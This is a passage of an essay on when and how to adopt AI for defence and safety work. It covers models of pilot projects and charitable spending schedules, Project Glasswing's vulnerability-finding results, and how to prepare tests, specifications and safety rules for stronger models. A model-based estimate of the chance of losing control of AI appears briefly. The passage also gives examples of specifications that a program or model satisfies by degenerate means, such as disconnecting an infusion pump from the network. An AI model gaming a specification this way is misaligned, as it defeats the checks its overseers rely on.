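Tewari adds a third choice for a business deciding when to adopt AI. Besides deploying a full system now or waiting, it can run a pilot, a small trial that teaches it how to use the technology. These options resemble building, waiting and preparing. The model has two dates, and a business that deploys at the first pays the full cost and earns money immediately, but its system may benefit from only part of later progress in AI. A business that runs a pilot or waits can see how good AI has become before deciding whether to deploy.

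Faster progress can make the pilot more attractive than full deployment. In one of Tewari's examples, today's AI has a value of 1, the next generation has an expected value of 1.8, and a system deployed now captures 20% of the improvement. The pilot is then worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and deployment −0.098. If the next generation's expected value is 2.4, the pilot's worth rises to 0.726 and deployment's only to 0.016. But if the deployed system could capture 90% of that improvement, deployment would be the best choice, with a worth of 0.947.

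Tewari also finds that a pilot beats waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. A port that tests one model on one crane may learn little that applies to the next model. But if it uses the trial to record what each crane must never do, it can give those rules to any later model.

The numbers are illustrations rather than estimates, and Tewari works at an investment firm that may own companies affected by the topic. The model also leaves out attackers. A business in the model loses only a period's income by waiting, but an attack could destroy a port's cranes while it waits. For a defender, the damage a deployed system prevents takes the place of the immediate income it would earn a business, so a high risk of attack favors deploying now.

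### How fast should a charitable fund spend?

Funders have to make this choice for a whole budget. Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built the Center on Long-Term Risk model to find the best spending schedule for a single funder who controls all the charitable money for reducing risks from AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI). The funder can pay for AI safety research or for influence over AI developers, and any money it saves earns a return.

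Research and influence combine into a measure of preparedness, S. If AGI arrives, the chance that it goes well is

1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

where l and S₀ depend on how hard the problem is. This curve is flat at first, then steep, then flat again. A funder near the steep part gains a lot by spending quickly, while one far below it may do better to save until it can afford to get there.

The model has about 40 inputs. Cook started the fund at $4 billion and had it grow by 20% a year at first, slowing to 8.5%. In the model, doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research. Cook wrote that he thought about each input for at least five minutes, and sometimes no longer.

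Cook and Corlouer concluded in 2022 that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year. They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3%. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best average rate until 2030 was about 30% a year if the median date for AGI was 2030, 12% if it was 2040 and 10% if it was 2050. The highest rate, 35%, was for a hard problem with a median date of 2030.

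The advice became more moderate when Cook replaced nearly all the single guesses with ranges. The best constant rate was then 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8% before then and 6% after. He warned that these results came from few samples.

In this model, information about AI timelines can greatly improve a funder's results, but only if it substantially changes the funder's beliefs. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compared a forecast with a median of 2027 to one with a median of 2039. A funder who went from near certainty in the later forecast to near certainty in the earlier one could improve its results by about 40% by changing its spending schedule. The opposite change in belief allowed an improvement of about 20%. Going from 40% to 60% confidence in either forecast allowed very little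 improvement.

### Weaknesses of the model

Cook and Corlouer thought their model's biggest omission was probably research that other people pay for. If universities or AI companies would solve the problem anyway, the funder's schedule matters much less. In a second version of the model, the funder's most intense work begins after the single most likely date for AGI, because the funder's resources are still growing faster than the chance of AGI is falling. A reader of the Center on Long-Term Risk's post found this result so counterintuitive that it might count against the model.

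The model also has an optional final period, in which the funder knows that AGI is close and spends quickly. The model calculates research growth by raising spending to a power, 0.3 in normal times and 0.05 in the final period, so how productive research looks in one period compared with the other depends on the unit of money. If the user enters $200 million as 200 (millions), research is much less productive in the final period than in normal times, but if the user enters it as 0.2 (billions), research is more productive in the final period. The main results leave out this period, so the problem doesn't affect them.

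For a choice between weak and strong AI, the model's most important omission is the possibility that AI will make research cheaper. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge this possibility, and users can change the inputs to allow for it. But the case for waiting depends on late spending buying a great deal of research, and the standard setting for the final period assumes almost the opposite, since doubling late spending produces only 3.5% more research.

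The effect of cheaper AI labor depends on what a fund buys. Suppose a fund spends 80% of its money on salaries, roughly the share Cotra gave for Open Philanthropy, and the rest on AI labor. If AI labor gets 13 times cheaper in a year, the same work costs the fund 18% less, so each dollar buys 1.23 times as much, about the same benefit as the 20% growth Cook assumed. A fund that bought only AI labor would get 13 times as much for its money, and its best spending schedule would probably be very different.

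### Is money useful after AGI arrives?

Michael Dickens, who writes about charitable giving, had built a simpler model with six inputs. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, a fund decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research, and it can use any money left over if AGI goes well. With a median date of 2050 for AGI, the best spending rate peaked at about 3% a year. With a median ten years away, the best rate was 5% a year for the first decade.

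That is far below Cook and Corlouer's highest rates. One likely reason is that their funder gets no value from money left over after AGI, while Dickens's fund does. In an earlier draft of his model, leftover money also had no value, and the fund spent much faster, in some cases spending everything it had.

The answer depends partly on how useful money will be after AGI. ScienceMon (2025) raised the question of giving faster in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, and Cook replied that money would most likely not be useful after AGI and that faster giving made sense.

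In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) plans his own donations around the date when AI transforms the world. If he knew the date, he would give an equal amount each year until then. Early gifts can have effects that build on each other, and later gifts benefit from better information. If the date is equally likely to be five or ten years away, he spreads half the money over five years and half over ten, giving 15% of the original fund in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. With a median of seven years and a full range of possible dates, he would begin at about 20% a year.

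This model leaves out investment returns. One commenter thought AI investments might earn 50–100% a year. Dickens usually assumes 5% and doubted that recent gains would continue. Neither of his models accounts for AI labor getting cheaper.

### Saving for the intelligence explosion

MacAskill and Tom Davidson do consider cheaper AI labor in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), though they argue qualitatively and don't calculate a schedule. They discuss the case for spending most charitable money during the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Investments might have grown 10- to 100-fold by then, and AI could replace human staff, so organizations could grow without the slow work of hiring. MacAskill worries that the plan could fail if good philanthropy depends on real-world lessons that can only be learned one after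 another. He and Davidson also think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026) cites a draft by MacAskill in which a large donor might give away 5% of its budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, a grantmaking platform that would benefit from faster giving, proposes 30–50%. Its main argument is that other donors also own AI investments, so a donor that waits may provide a smaller share of total funding. A donor with $1 billion might provide half of all funding this year. If everyone's investments grow tenfold and the other donors then start giving, the same donor's $10 billion could be about 1% of a year's funding. Cook and Corlouer's model omits this effect because it has only one funder.

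Manifund also argues that new organizations need time to learn what works and earn trust. *We need unhobbled donors* similarly argues that credibility with policymakers can take years to build, and concludes that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. These arguments are strongest for grants that pay people and weaker for a grant that would only buy AI labor to write proofs, since a later model could do that work without first earning anyone's trust.

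### What if safety research gets more productive?

In a newer model, an AI company divides its computing power among safety research, research on stronger AI, and customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top human experts in 18 months. At the company's normal pace, with 5% of computing power going to safety, the chance of losing control of AI during that time is 75%. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario rather than estimating it.

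Gan then considers moving some computing power from customers to safety. If safety gets a constant 14.8% of the computing power, the chance of losing control falls to 57.7%. If the company instead starts with more than a third on safety and reduces the share later, the chance falls to 51.0% for the same total loss to customers. Early safety research protects against more of the danger. Customers also lose less when the company takes the computing power early, because it then has fewer chips and weaker models.

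The case for doing safety research early weakens if the research becomes more productive over time. In Gan's main version, that productivity is constant. For safety's share to rise over time relative to customers' share, productivity would have to grow by more than 5.5% a month, which nearly doubles it each year. That is a minimum, and the full requirement gets stricter toward the end, when less danger remains to protect against. If safety research improved as fast as benchmark prices fall, its productivity would grow by about 21% a month, well above the minimum. But as with the port's software, only the part of safety research that AI can do would improve that quickly.

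## What happened when defenders got a stronger model first?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations early access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in their own software. The public had access only to weaker models.

According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, the partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the foundation itself, which supports many open-source projects. Anthropic hadn't built Mythos Preview specially for security work. It explains that the model is good at finding flaws because it is good at understanding and changing complicated software in general. Other companies were also making their models better at coding, so those models were likely to gain the same skill.

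Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious harm. Project Glasswing was therefore a deliberate attempt to give defenders the kind of adaptation buffer that Toner describes.

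### What they had found by May

According to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two of four grades, by May 22. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them in the top two grades, and its engineers thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. The model also helped with other security work, such as stopping a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million at one bank.

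Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. It found 23,019 *candidates*, suspected flaws of any severity that people still had to check, and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, with a little help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real flaws and that 1,094 (62.4%) were in fact high or critical. The model had therefore overrated the severity of almost a third of the real flaws.

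One of the real vulnerabilities was in wolfSSL, a security library that runs on billions of devices. An attacker could have used it to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity and set up a fake bank site that looked genuine. The maintainers have since fixed it.

Most repairs took much longer. Anthropic estimated that it had reported about 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, and that they had patched 75. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists totals for flaws of every severity, with 1,596 reported to 281 projects and 97 patched.

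Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it, and most of that time had not yet passed. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may have missed some patches. It also admitted that maintainers were overloaded. They took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

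### Firefox with a weaker and a stronger model

Mozilla searched the code of its Firefox browser with two Claude models a few months apart, which is the closest thing to a direct comparison of weak and strong AI on the same defensive job. Starting in February, its security team used Claude Opus 4.6 to scan nearly 6,000 files, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. That search led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox 148. The team then tried an early version of Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 more. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla as saying its team felt "vertigo" at the results.

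The second search found about 12 times as many flaws, even though the first had already removed some of the easier ones. The stronger model may not account for the whole increase, because Mozilla's engineers had more practice by then and may have searched more code or spent more on computing. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws it had seen, but its engineers could not have found 271 of them so quickly without the model.

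If Mozilla had skipped the February search, Mythos Preview would probably have found most of the same 22 flaws in the spring. The February search therefore protected Firefox's users from those flaws a couple of months earlier and gave Mozilla's engineers some practice in handling AI reports. It found less than 8% of the 293 flaws that the two searches removed. The search was obsolete within a season, which would have been more expensive for anyone who had paid human experts to do it.

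The February search was still worth doing if attackers might have found even one of those flaws before April. Its value came almost entirely from fixing the flaws sooner, because by April they could have been found without it.

### From May to November

In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organizations, including power, water and healthcare companies. In August, it let business customers scan their own code with a newer model, Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), these customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't give the model instructions directly, so they can't ask it to write an attack.

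The table compares the May totals for open-source software with the latest ones, which Anthropic (2026) published on November 2. The totals cover flaws of every grade, including some that other Claude models found.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
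| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Claude produced about 640 new candidates each week, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws, and maintainers patched about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the flaws Anthropic has already reported. The true backlog is probably smaller, since some reports are mistaken and some patches go unnoticed. But Anthropic removed many duplicate reports from its totals shortly before November 2, and without that correction the share patched would look lower.

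Human review also fell behind. In early October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Less than four weeks later there were almost 9,000 more candidates, but outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 in total, confirming 94.2% of them as real. Many of the confirmed flaws were still unreported because nobody had time to report them.

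Anthropic responded by letting maintainers get reports without waiting for human review. Projects can sign up for its free service, *OSS Scanner* (2026), which sends them reports straight from the model. Maintainers get the reports sooner but have to check them themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed, and it recommends the service only to those that can keep up with the reports they get now.

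Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by early November. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that 19 of the first 34 were not vulnerabilities, and that Stenberg rated six others as low severity. A maintainer in that position has to read several reports to find one that needs a fix, and cheaper AI labor only increases the number of reports.

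### Can outsiders trust the numbers?

The security expert Bruce Schneier had called Mozilla's 271 fixes extraordinary in April, but he was much less impressed by the progress report. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it weird that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and he thought the data seemed "fishy". He objected that Anthropic kept the details to itself and expected people to take its word. He wrote that Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws, although press coverage had led people to believe it was.

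Anthropic had already explained in May that it was withholding the details because anyone who reads a full description of a flaw can attack people who haven't installed the fix. To let outsiders check its record later, it publishes a ledger with a *hash* of each finding, a short code computed from the full description. When Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the code to see whether the text has changed, though this doesn't prove that the flaw was serious.

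The claim about other models is harder to settle. One of Schneier's readers replied that he couldn't know it was false either, since he didn't have the data he complained was missing. Some outside evidence does count against him. AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated network attacks, and the security company XBOW called it a "significant step up over all existing models" on a test of attacks on websites. But Anthropic picked the XBOW quotation, and both tests measure attacking more than finding flaws in code. Anthropic also concedes that many models already on sale can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. If so, maintainers would have faced a flood of reports in 2026 even without Mythos Preview.

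Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed the project's results since April. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger marks only 217 flaws as fixed, just 15 more than in early September. Anthropic's overall count of fixed flaws on the same date was 629, and the slow growth of the ledger's figure may partly reflect when Anthropic updates it. On either count, maintainers have fixed less than 2% of the candidates.

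Garrity also asks how the share of real flaws could rise to 94.2% while Anthropic was marking 1,670 ledger entries as duplicates and withdrawing 419. This is probably because Anthropic counts a finding as real if the bug exists, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it. So 94.2% is a fair measure of how often the model is right about the code, but it greatly overstates how often a maintainer learns something useful, as Stenberg's experience suggests. Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when his article appeared.

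### Attackers got faster too

VulnCheck's other criticism is that the flaws haven't been very dangerous. It traced 442 entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them, or 0.45%. But attackers ignore most flaws. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, reports that the catalogue gained more than 67,000 entries in roughly the first nine months of 2026, while Google counted 141 flaws that attackers exploited between January and August, or about 0.2%. The two companies count exploitation differently, so the comparison is rough, but two in 442 isn't unusually low. A low rate would also be consistent with defenders fixing the flaws first.

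The count of 141 exploited flaws comes from *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which Google's threat researchers published on September 30. That count already exceeded the 127 for all of 2025, and at the same pace it would reach about 212 by the end of the year. The number of flaws disclosed each month roughly doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. The researchers concluded that AI is also changing which kinds of flaws people find. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the flaws AI discovers are more likely to let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer.

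Google thinks attacks have risen mainly because attackers are quickly exploiting flaws that are already public, and less because they have many secret ones. It suspects that they use AI to study patches and announcements because this is easier than finding new flaws. In one case, an AI agent built by another company found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software, and the finding became public in February. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days, and five more within a week.

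This makes slow updating more dangerous. People who install the fixes promptly are safer than before, but those who take six months may be worse off than if nobody had looked for the flaws.

Attackers may not need the patch to find a flaw. In September, Schneier quoted the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026). Madhavapeddy had tested this on a flaw in open-source software. He knew only roughly what the flaw was about, but his AI agents found it, and he could have exploited it well before the public fix. Open-source projects usually handle a serious flaw under an *embargo*, in which a small group works on the fix and tells no one else until it is ready. Simon Willison commented that embargoes as now run seem incompatible with agents this fast. If a careless remark is enough for agents to find a flaw, attackers may start working on an exploit before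 defenders publish anything.

This is one maintainer's experience, and nobody has measured how often it happens. Madhavapeddy proposes writing and releasing patches faster, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). That depends on the people and procedures that were already the slowest part of Project Glasswing.

Attackers are also starting to use AI to find new flaws. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first attacker Google had seen with a tool, probably developed with AI's help, for exploiting a previously unknown flaw. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the plan first. By November, attackers were shifting to autonomous attacks, according to Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense*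 (2026). Google sells products that defend against such attacks, so it benefits when people take the threat seriously.

### Could defenders have prepared for the flood?

Anthropic wrote in May that progress in software security used to be limited by how quickly flaws could be found, and is now limited by how quickly people can check, report and patch them. Much of the capacity to check, report and patch flaws doesn't depend on which model finds them, so people could have started building it years earlier. They could have trained reviewers and signed contracts with security firms. Maintainers could have practiced releasing urgent fixes and written better automated tests, which quickly show whether a patch breaks anything.

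Suppose two volunteers maintain a library and together can fix three flaws a week. A new model finds 40 real flaws. The volunteers need just over 13 weeks to fix them, slightly longer than the usual 90 days before the details become public. A model that found the same flaws twice as fast would not help them. A third volunteer who worked as fast as the others would cut the time to about nine weeks. But a newcomer may need months to learn the code, so the project would have had to recruit one before the reports began.

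The results so far are consistent with this. Mozilla, which has its own security team, fixed 271 flaws in a single release. Companies that scanned their own code with Claude Security, an Anthropic product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, although they were using Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic sent them. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to who does the repairs. The companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a slow exchange of confidential reports.

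The project's budget did little to correct this at first. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of its models and gave $4 million to open-source organizations to help maintainers respond. That is up to 25 times as much for AI labor as for the people who had to deal with the results. In June it said it would steadily move its support from finding flaws toward fixing them, and in August it set up a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. The fund provides Claude credits, though, so it helps most with the work that AI can do.

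Models may come to do more of this work. Many partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches, and a later model might check its own findings well enough that maintainers could trust them. Reviewers trained in 2025 would then lose some of their value too, though later than the people who searched for flaws. That still seemed some way off in November, when curl's maintainer was rejecting more than half of the reports he had reviewed.

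What maintainers needed is also easier to see in hindsight. Anthropic recalls that most of the AI reports they received in 2025 were worthless. A funder who asked them that year what would help might well have paid for a filter against junk reports, and been left with too few people to fix the flaws when reports of real ones arrived a year later. This is the nearsightedness Ord describes, and it affects preparation as much as building. Funding a maintainer would have been useful whether the reports were junk or real.

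Nobody can say how much difference better preparation would have made, because there is no comparison case in which the same maintainers had twice the staff when Mythos Preview arrived. Mozilla and the business customers are an imperfect substitute because they had more money and full control of their code as well as more people, and any of these could explain why they were faster. The counts also cover only whether a maintainer has released a patch, not how many users have installed it, which determines whether an attack succeeds.

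Software is also unusually easy to repair, because copying a fix costs almost nothing and a browser can update itself overnight. But Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) notes that industrial control systems and medical devices get updates only every few months or years, because operators may need a regulator's approval or can't easily switch the equipment off. Vaccines and protective equipment take longer still, even if a model can design them quickly.

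## What can be prepared now for stronger AI to use later?

In 2026, the open-source maintainers had too few reviewers and too little time to release fixes, and a stronger model did not relieve either shortage. Before the next model arrives, other defenders can look for similar gaps and fill those that will exist regardless of the model.

Forethought divides what people can improve in advance into four inputs: data, including ways to grade a task; add-ons to a model, such as scaffolding or extra training; the share of computing power that goes to protective work; and barriers to adoption that have little to do with AI, such as an awkward interface or an unprepared institution. The best one to work on is the one most likely to delay the project.

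In her 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra suggests asking what the AI of the critical period will be "most comparatively disadvantaged in", and doing that now. Her candidates are building physical infrastructure and building social consensus. An example of the second is the idea that the United States and China might agree to slow AI down and spend computing power on shared problems. She thinks such an idea takes years to become familiar enough for leaders to consider, though AI could then work out the details.

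By this rule, the value of preparing something now depends on how much time it will save later, which can be very different from how long it takes now. Suppose a health agency can finish one of two jobs before a stronger model arrives. Its staff would need three months to write a set of test cases, which the new model could write in a day. Getting legal approval to use AI on patient data would also take three months, and the new model wouldn't speed that up. Finishing the approval now would therefore save three months later, while finishing the test cases would save a day. The test cases may still be worth writing if the agency can use them with today's models, or if it wants to check the new model against cases that model didn't write.

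### Good and bad examples

An example records a task, someone's attempt at it and whether the attempt was good enough. A team can collect examples with little extra effort by saving its ordinary work. Forethought recommends keeping working notes and conversations too, since a finished report usually leaves out the dead ends. For a tool that helps people avoid big mistakes, Forethought suggests collecting errors that people have identified.

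Developers can later train a model on the examples, and users can put a few of them in its instructions. Bad examples are also useful for testing the checks. Suppose a hospital's automatic check accepts 98 of 100 good repairs, but also accepts 40 of 100 bad ones. A team that had kept only its successes would have missed the second problem.

Examples stay useful as long as people want the task done the same way. Examples of bad work may go out of date sooner, because a stronger model will probably make fewer obvious mistakes and more subtle ones.

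### Tests that score a result

Automatic tests can be ready before any model can make full use of them, as happened with the fuzz tests behind the October 2026 library proofs. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that all of those libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project.

Good tests can come from material made for other purposes. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had AI models write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions. They checked the specifications with the site's official tests and with "hacks", inputs that competitors had devised to break each other's programs. The hacks exposed mistakes that the official tests missed. When Agarwal and colleagues asked an AI to judge the specifications instead, it missed 26% of the failures that their tests caught.

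How long a test stays useful depends on its purpose. A test that ranks models can quickly become too easy as new models arrive, as happened with AISI's Zero Energy network. But a test that checks whether a repair works, such as whether a heart monitor sounds its alarm within the required five seconds, is still useful when every model can pass it. The owner should keep some test cases private so that they don't end up in training data.

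### Specifications and the empty list

Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs someone tried, a proof covers every input the specification allows, but it doesn't show that the specification itself is correct.

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, but specifies only that no number in the output may be smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. A proof checker will accept a correct proof that the program meets the specification, even though it doesn't sort the list.

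Besides the right order, the specification must require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each appearing the same number of times. If it required only the right order and the same length, a program given 3, 1, 2 could return 0, 0, 0. If it also required every number in the output to appear in the input, the program could still return 1, 1, 1. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, include a clause requiring the same numbers and counts in their specification for a harder sorting problem. Their experts needed several person-weeks to write and cross-check specifications for 164 short problems like it.

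AI models make the same kind of mistake. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that should return the shortest list in a collection. The AI-written specification required the answer to have the right length but did not require it to come from the collection. For the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would have allowed the answer [9].

Wang and colleagues examined 7,081 AI-written specifications whose programs had passed the proof checker. Only 42.3% passed three further checks of their meaning without a warning. This probably overstates the problem, because many warnings came only from a failed attempt to prove that the specification matched a reference. The firmer result is that 23.6% failed on specific test cases.

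A team can prepare a specification now by asking the people who run a system what it must always or never do, and writing down the answers in plain language. These answers can outlast the program. For example, "The pump must never exceed the dose the nurse has set" is still the right rule after someone rewrites the software in another programming language. A formal version of the rule may need translating for a new proof tool, but later AI can probably do that.

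### Records of how experts decide

A useful record of a repair includes what the engineer knew at the time, the options, which one they chose and why, and how it turned out. The finished repair doesn't show which options the engineer rejected, or why. The outcome matters because a model that only imitates past decisions will also copy the bad ones.

Some expertise will lose its value much sooner than other expertise. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, is paying several teams to protect hospital equipment from hackers. According to ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats*, the company Hawksbill will model how expert hackers think and make decisions, and another, HRL, aims to build a tool that mimics their workflows. But AI is already good at hacking, so later models may have little to learn from human hackers. A hospital engineer's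 knowledge of how to judge whether a ventilator can safely go offline for an hour is harder for AI to get from other sources, and it stays useful until the equipment or the ward's routine changes.

### Permissions and agreements

A defender needs the legal right to let AI work on a system, and the AI needs technical access, such as an account, the source code and a device to test on. Getting these usually takes meetings, legal advice and signatures, which a better model will speed up only a little. Cotra points out that many small rules make it harder for governments than for companies to adopt AI. She worries that regulators could end up with far less capable tools than the companies they regulate.

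Permission to use AI lasts longer if it doesn't name a product. A hospital could allow any model that passes its tests to propose repairs, and require an engineer to approve each repair. It then wouldn't need a new permission when a better model came out. The model's access should stay switched off until someone needs it, since attackers can misuse an idle account with wide powers.

The people who must adopt a defense also have to agree to it. Forethought notes that some users will want better privacy protection first, or a brand they trust. A device maker might promise to review a proposed repair within ten days, and a hospital might set aside one night a month for installing repairs. These agreements can last for years, but they may stop working when the people who made them leave. Installing a harmless update once a year is an easy way to check that they still work.

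### Software built around one model

Prompts, scaffolding and extra training for a particular model go out of date soonest. A team can limit the loss by keeping the work that later models can use separate. If it writes fifty safety rules into a prompt and adjusts the wording until one model follows them all, it may have to repeat much of that work for the next model. Keeping the rules in their own file, with a test for each, lets the team rewrite the prompt in an afternoon and see immediately which rules the new model breaks.

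### Repairing hospital software

Automatic repair of hospital software needs nearly all these kinds of preparation. Companies patch consumer products in days or weeks, but ARPA-H's *UPGRADE* explains that healthcare technology can take more than a year to patch at scale. Patching is slow because hospital equipment is hard to switch off, and hospitals have a huge number of connected devices and limited IT resources. ARPA-H has committed up to $43 million to ten teams, aiming to secure equipment in days instead of months.

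Setting up such a program is also slow. ARPA-H asked for ideas in May 2024, according to Healthcare Brew's *A pro explains how to upgrade patch management in healthcare* (2024). One of the ten teams, at Vanderbilt University, announced its funding 21 months later, in February 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after that, so general-purpose models were finding flaws in large numbers before the team had much time to build anything.

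The ARPA-H UPGRADE program has four technical areas. General models are increasingly good at two of them, detecting flaws and developing defenses. The other two will probably stay useful for longer. One is a platform for managing repairs, and the other is *digital twins*, software copies of equipment on which engineers can try a repair without risk to patients. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt researchers receive funding for ARPA-H UPGRADE project to protect medical devices* (2026) describes a plan to test repairs in an emulated hospital that includes how staff use each device. People will give the final approval, and three device makers and staff from the university's medical center are taking part.

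A smaller team at one group of hospitals might want AI to repair its infusion pumps, which deliver medicine into a patient's vein. The team could finish the work listed in the table this year, without having chosen a model.

| Finish this year | How to make it | What puts it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| List of pumps, software versions and locations | Scan the network and walk the wards | Any purchase or update |
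| Safety rules | Nurses, engineers and the manufacturer agree on them | A new feature or use |
| Test bench | Connect spare or emulated pumps and replay a normal day | New hardware |
| Past repairs, good and bad | Collect service records and ask engineers for their reasons | Retirement of the pumps |
| Approval and undo procedure | Name who approves a repair and practice reversing one | Staff or policy changes |
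| Agreement with the manufacturer | Settle access to code, review times and liability | The end of the contract |

The safety rules have to cover what the pump must keep doing as well as what it must not do. If the only instruction is to remove a flaw in the pump's network software, a model could disconnect the pump from the network. This would keep hackers out, but the nurses' station would no longer receive alarms.

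The team should also find out which item will hold up the others. Suppose the manufacturer's agreement takes four months and the test bench takes three, and the team can work on both at once. If it builds only the bench this year, it saves no time later, because it will still have to wait four months for the agreement. If it gets only the agreement, it saves one month, and if it finishes both, it saves all four months.

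### Could stronger AI do the preparation too?

If later AI can write proofs in an afternoon, perhaps it can also write the examples, tests and specifications. The best evidence for this objection is *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), which tested three AI agents on CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 problems that each require a specification, a program and a proof. The strongest agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems, and the weakest did so for 87.0%.

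The audit also found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 specifications that people had written as the correct answers. The benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. So a defender who pays experts to write formal specifications now may get flawed ones that a later model has to correct. However, the agents judged whether their own specifications were valid, although Sosso and colleagues inspected the strongest agent's work. The problems are also short exercises, far simpler than the software of an infusion pump.

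Some of the less favorable results may understate what AI can do. Wang and colleagues mostly tested older models, such as GPT-4o. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the best model of late 2025 scored 28%. But a specification passed only if an AI could prove that the specification gave the right verdict on each correct test case, and the best AI could do this for only 30% of the experts' own specifications. The low score may reflect weak proving more than bad specifications.

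The problem is harder to dismiss when the existing program is wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models 903 faulty programs, each with a description of what the program should do. A faithful specification would make the proof fail and so reveal the fault. GPT-5.5 wrote a faithful specification for only 26% of the programs. In 33 cases the faulty program passed, usually because the specification had copied the fault. The true success rate may be well above 26%, since the automatic grading couldn't classify the specifications for a third of the programs and the models ran without extended reasoning. Even so, a team that wants AI to find mistakes should describe what the software is meant to do separately from the code.

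Writing that description also requires people to make choices. For 13 of the CLEVER problems, the wording allowed a defensible reading that differed from the official one. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to list every reasonable reading of the problems it had not yet matched. Of the 24 whose official answer was sound, one of Claude's readings matched that answer in only 9. A hospital might have to choose what a pump should do when its sensor fails. Stopping could deprive a patient of a vital drug, and continuing could cause an overdose. A model can explain both dangers and may recommend an answer, but it can't tell from the code which risk the hospital has decided to accept.

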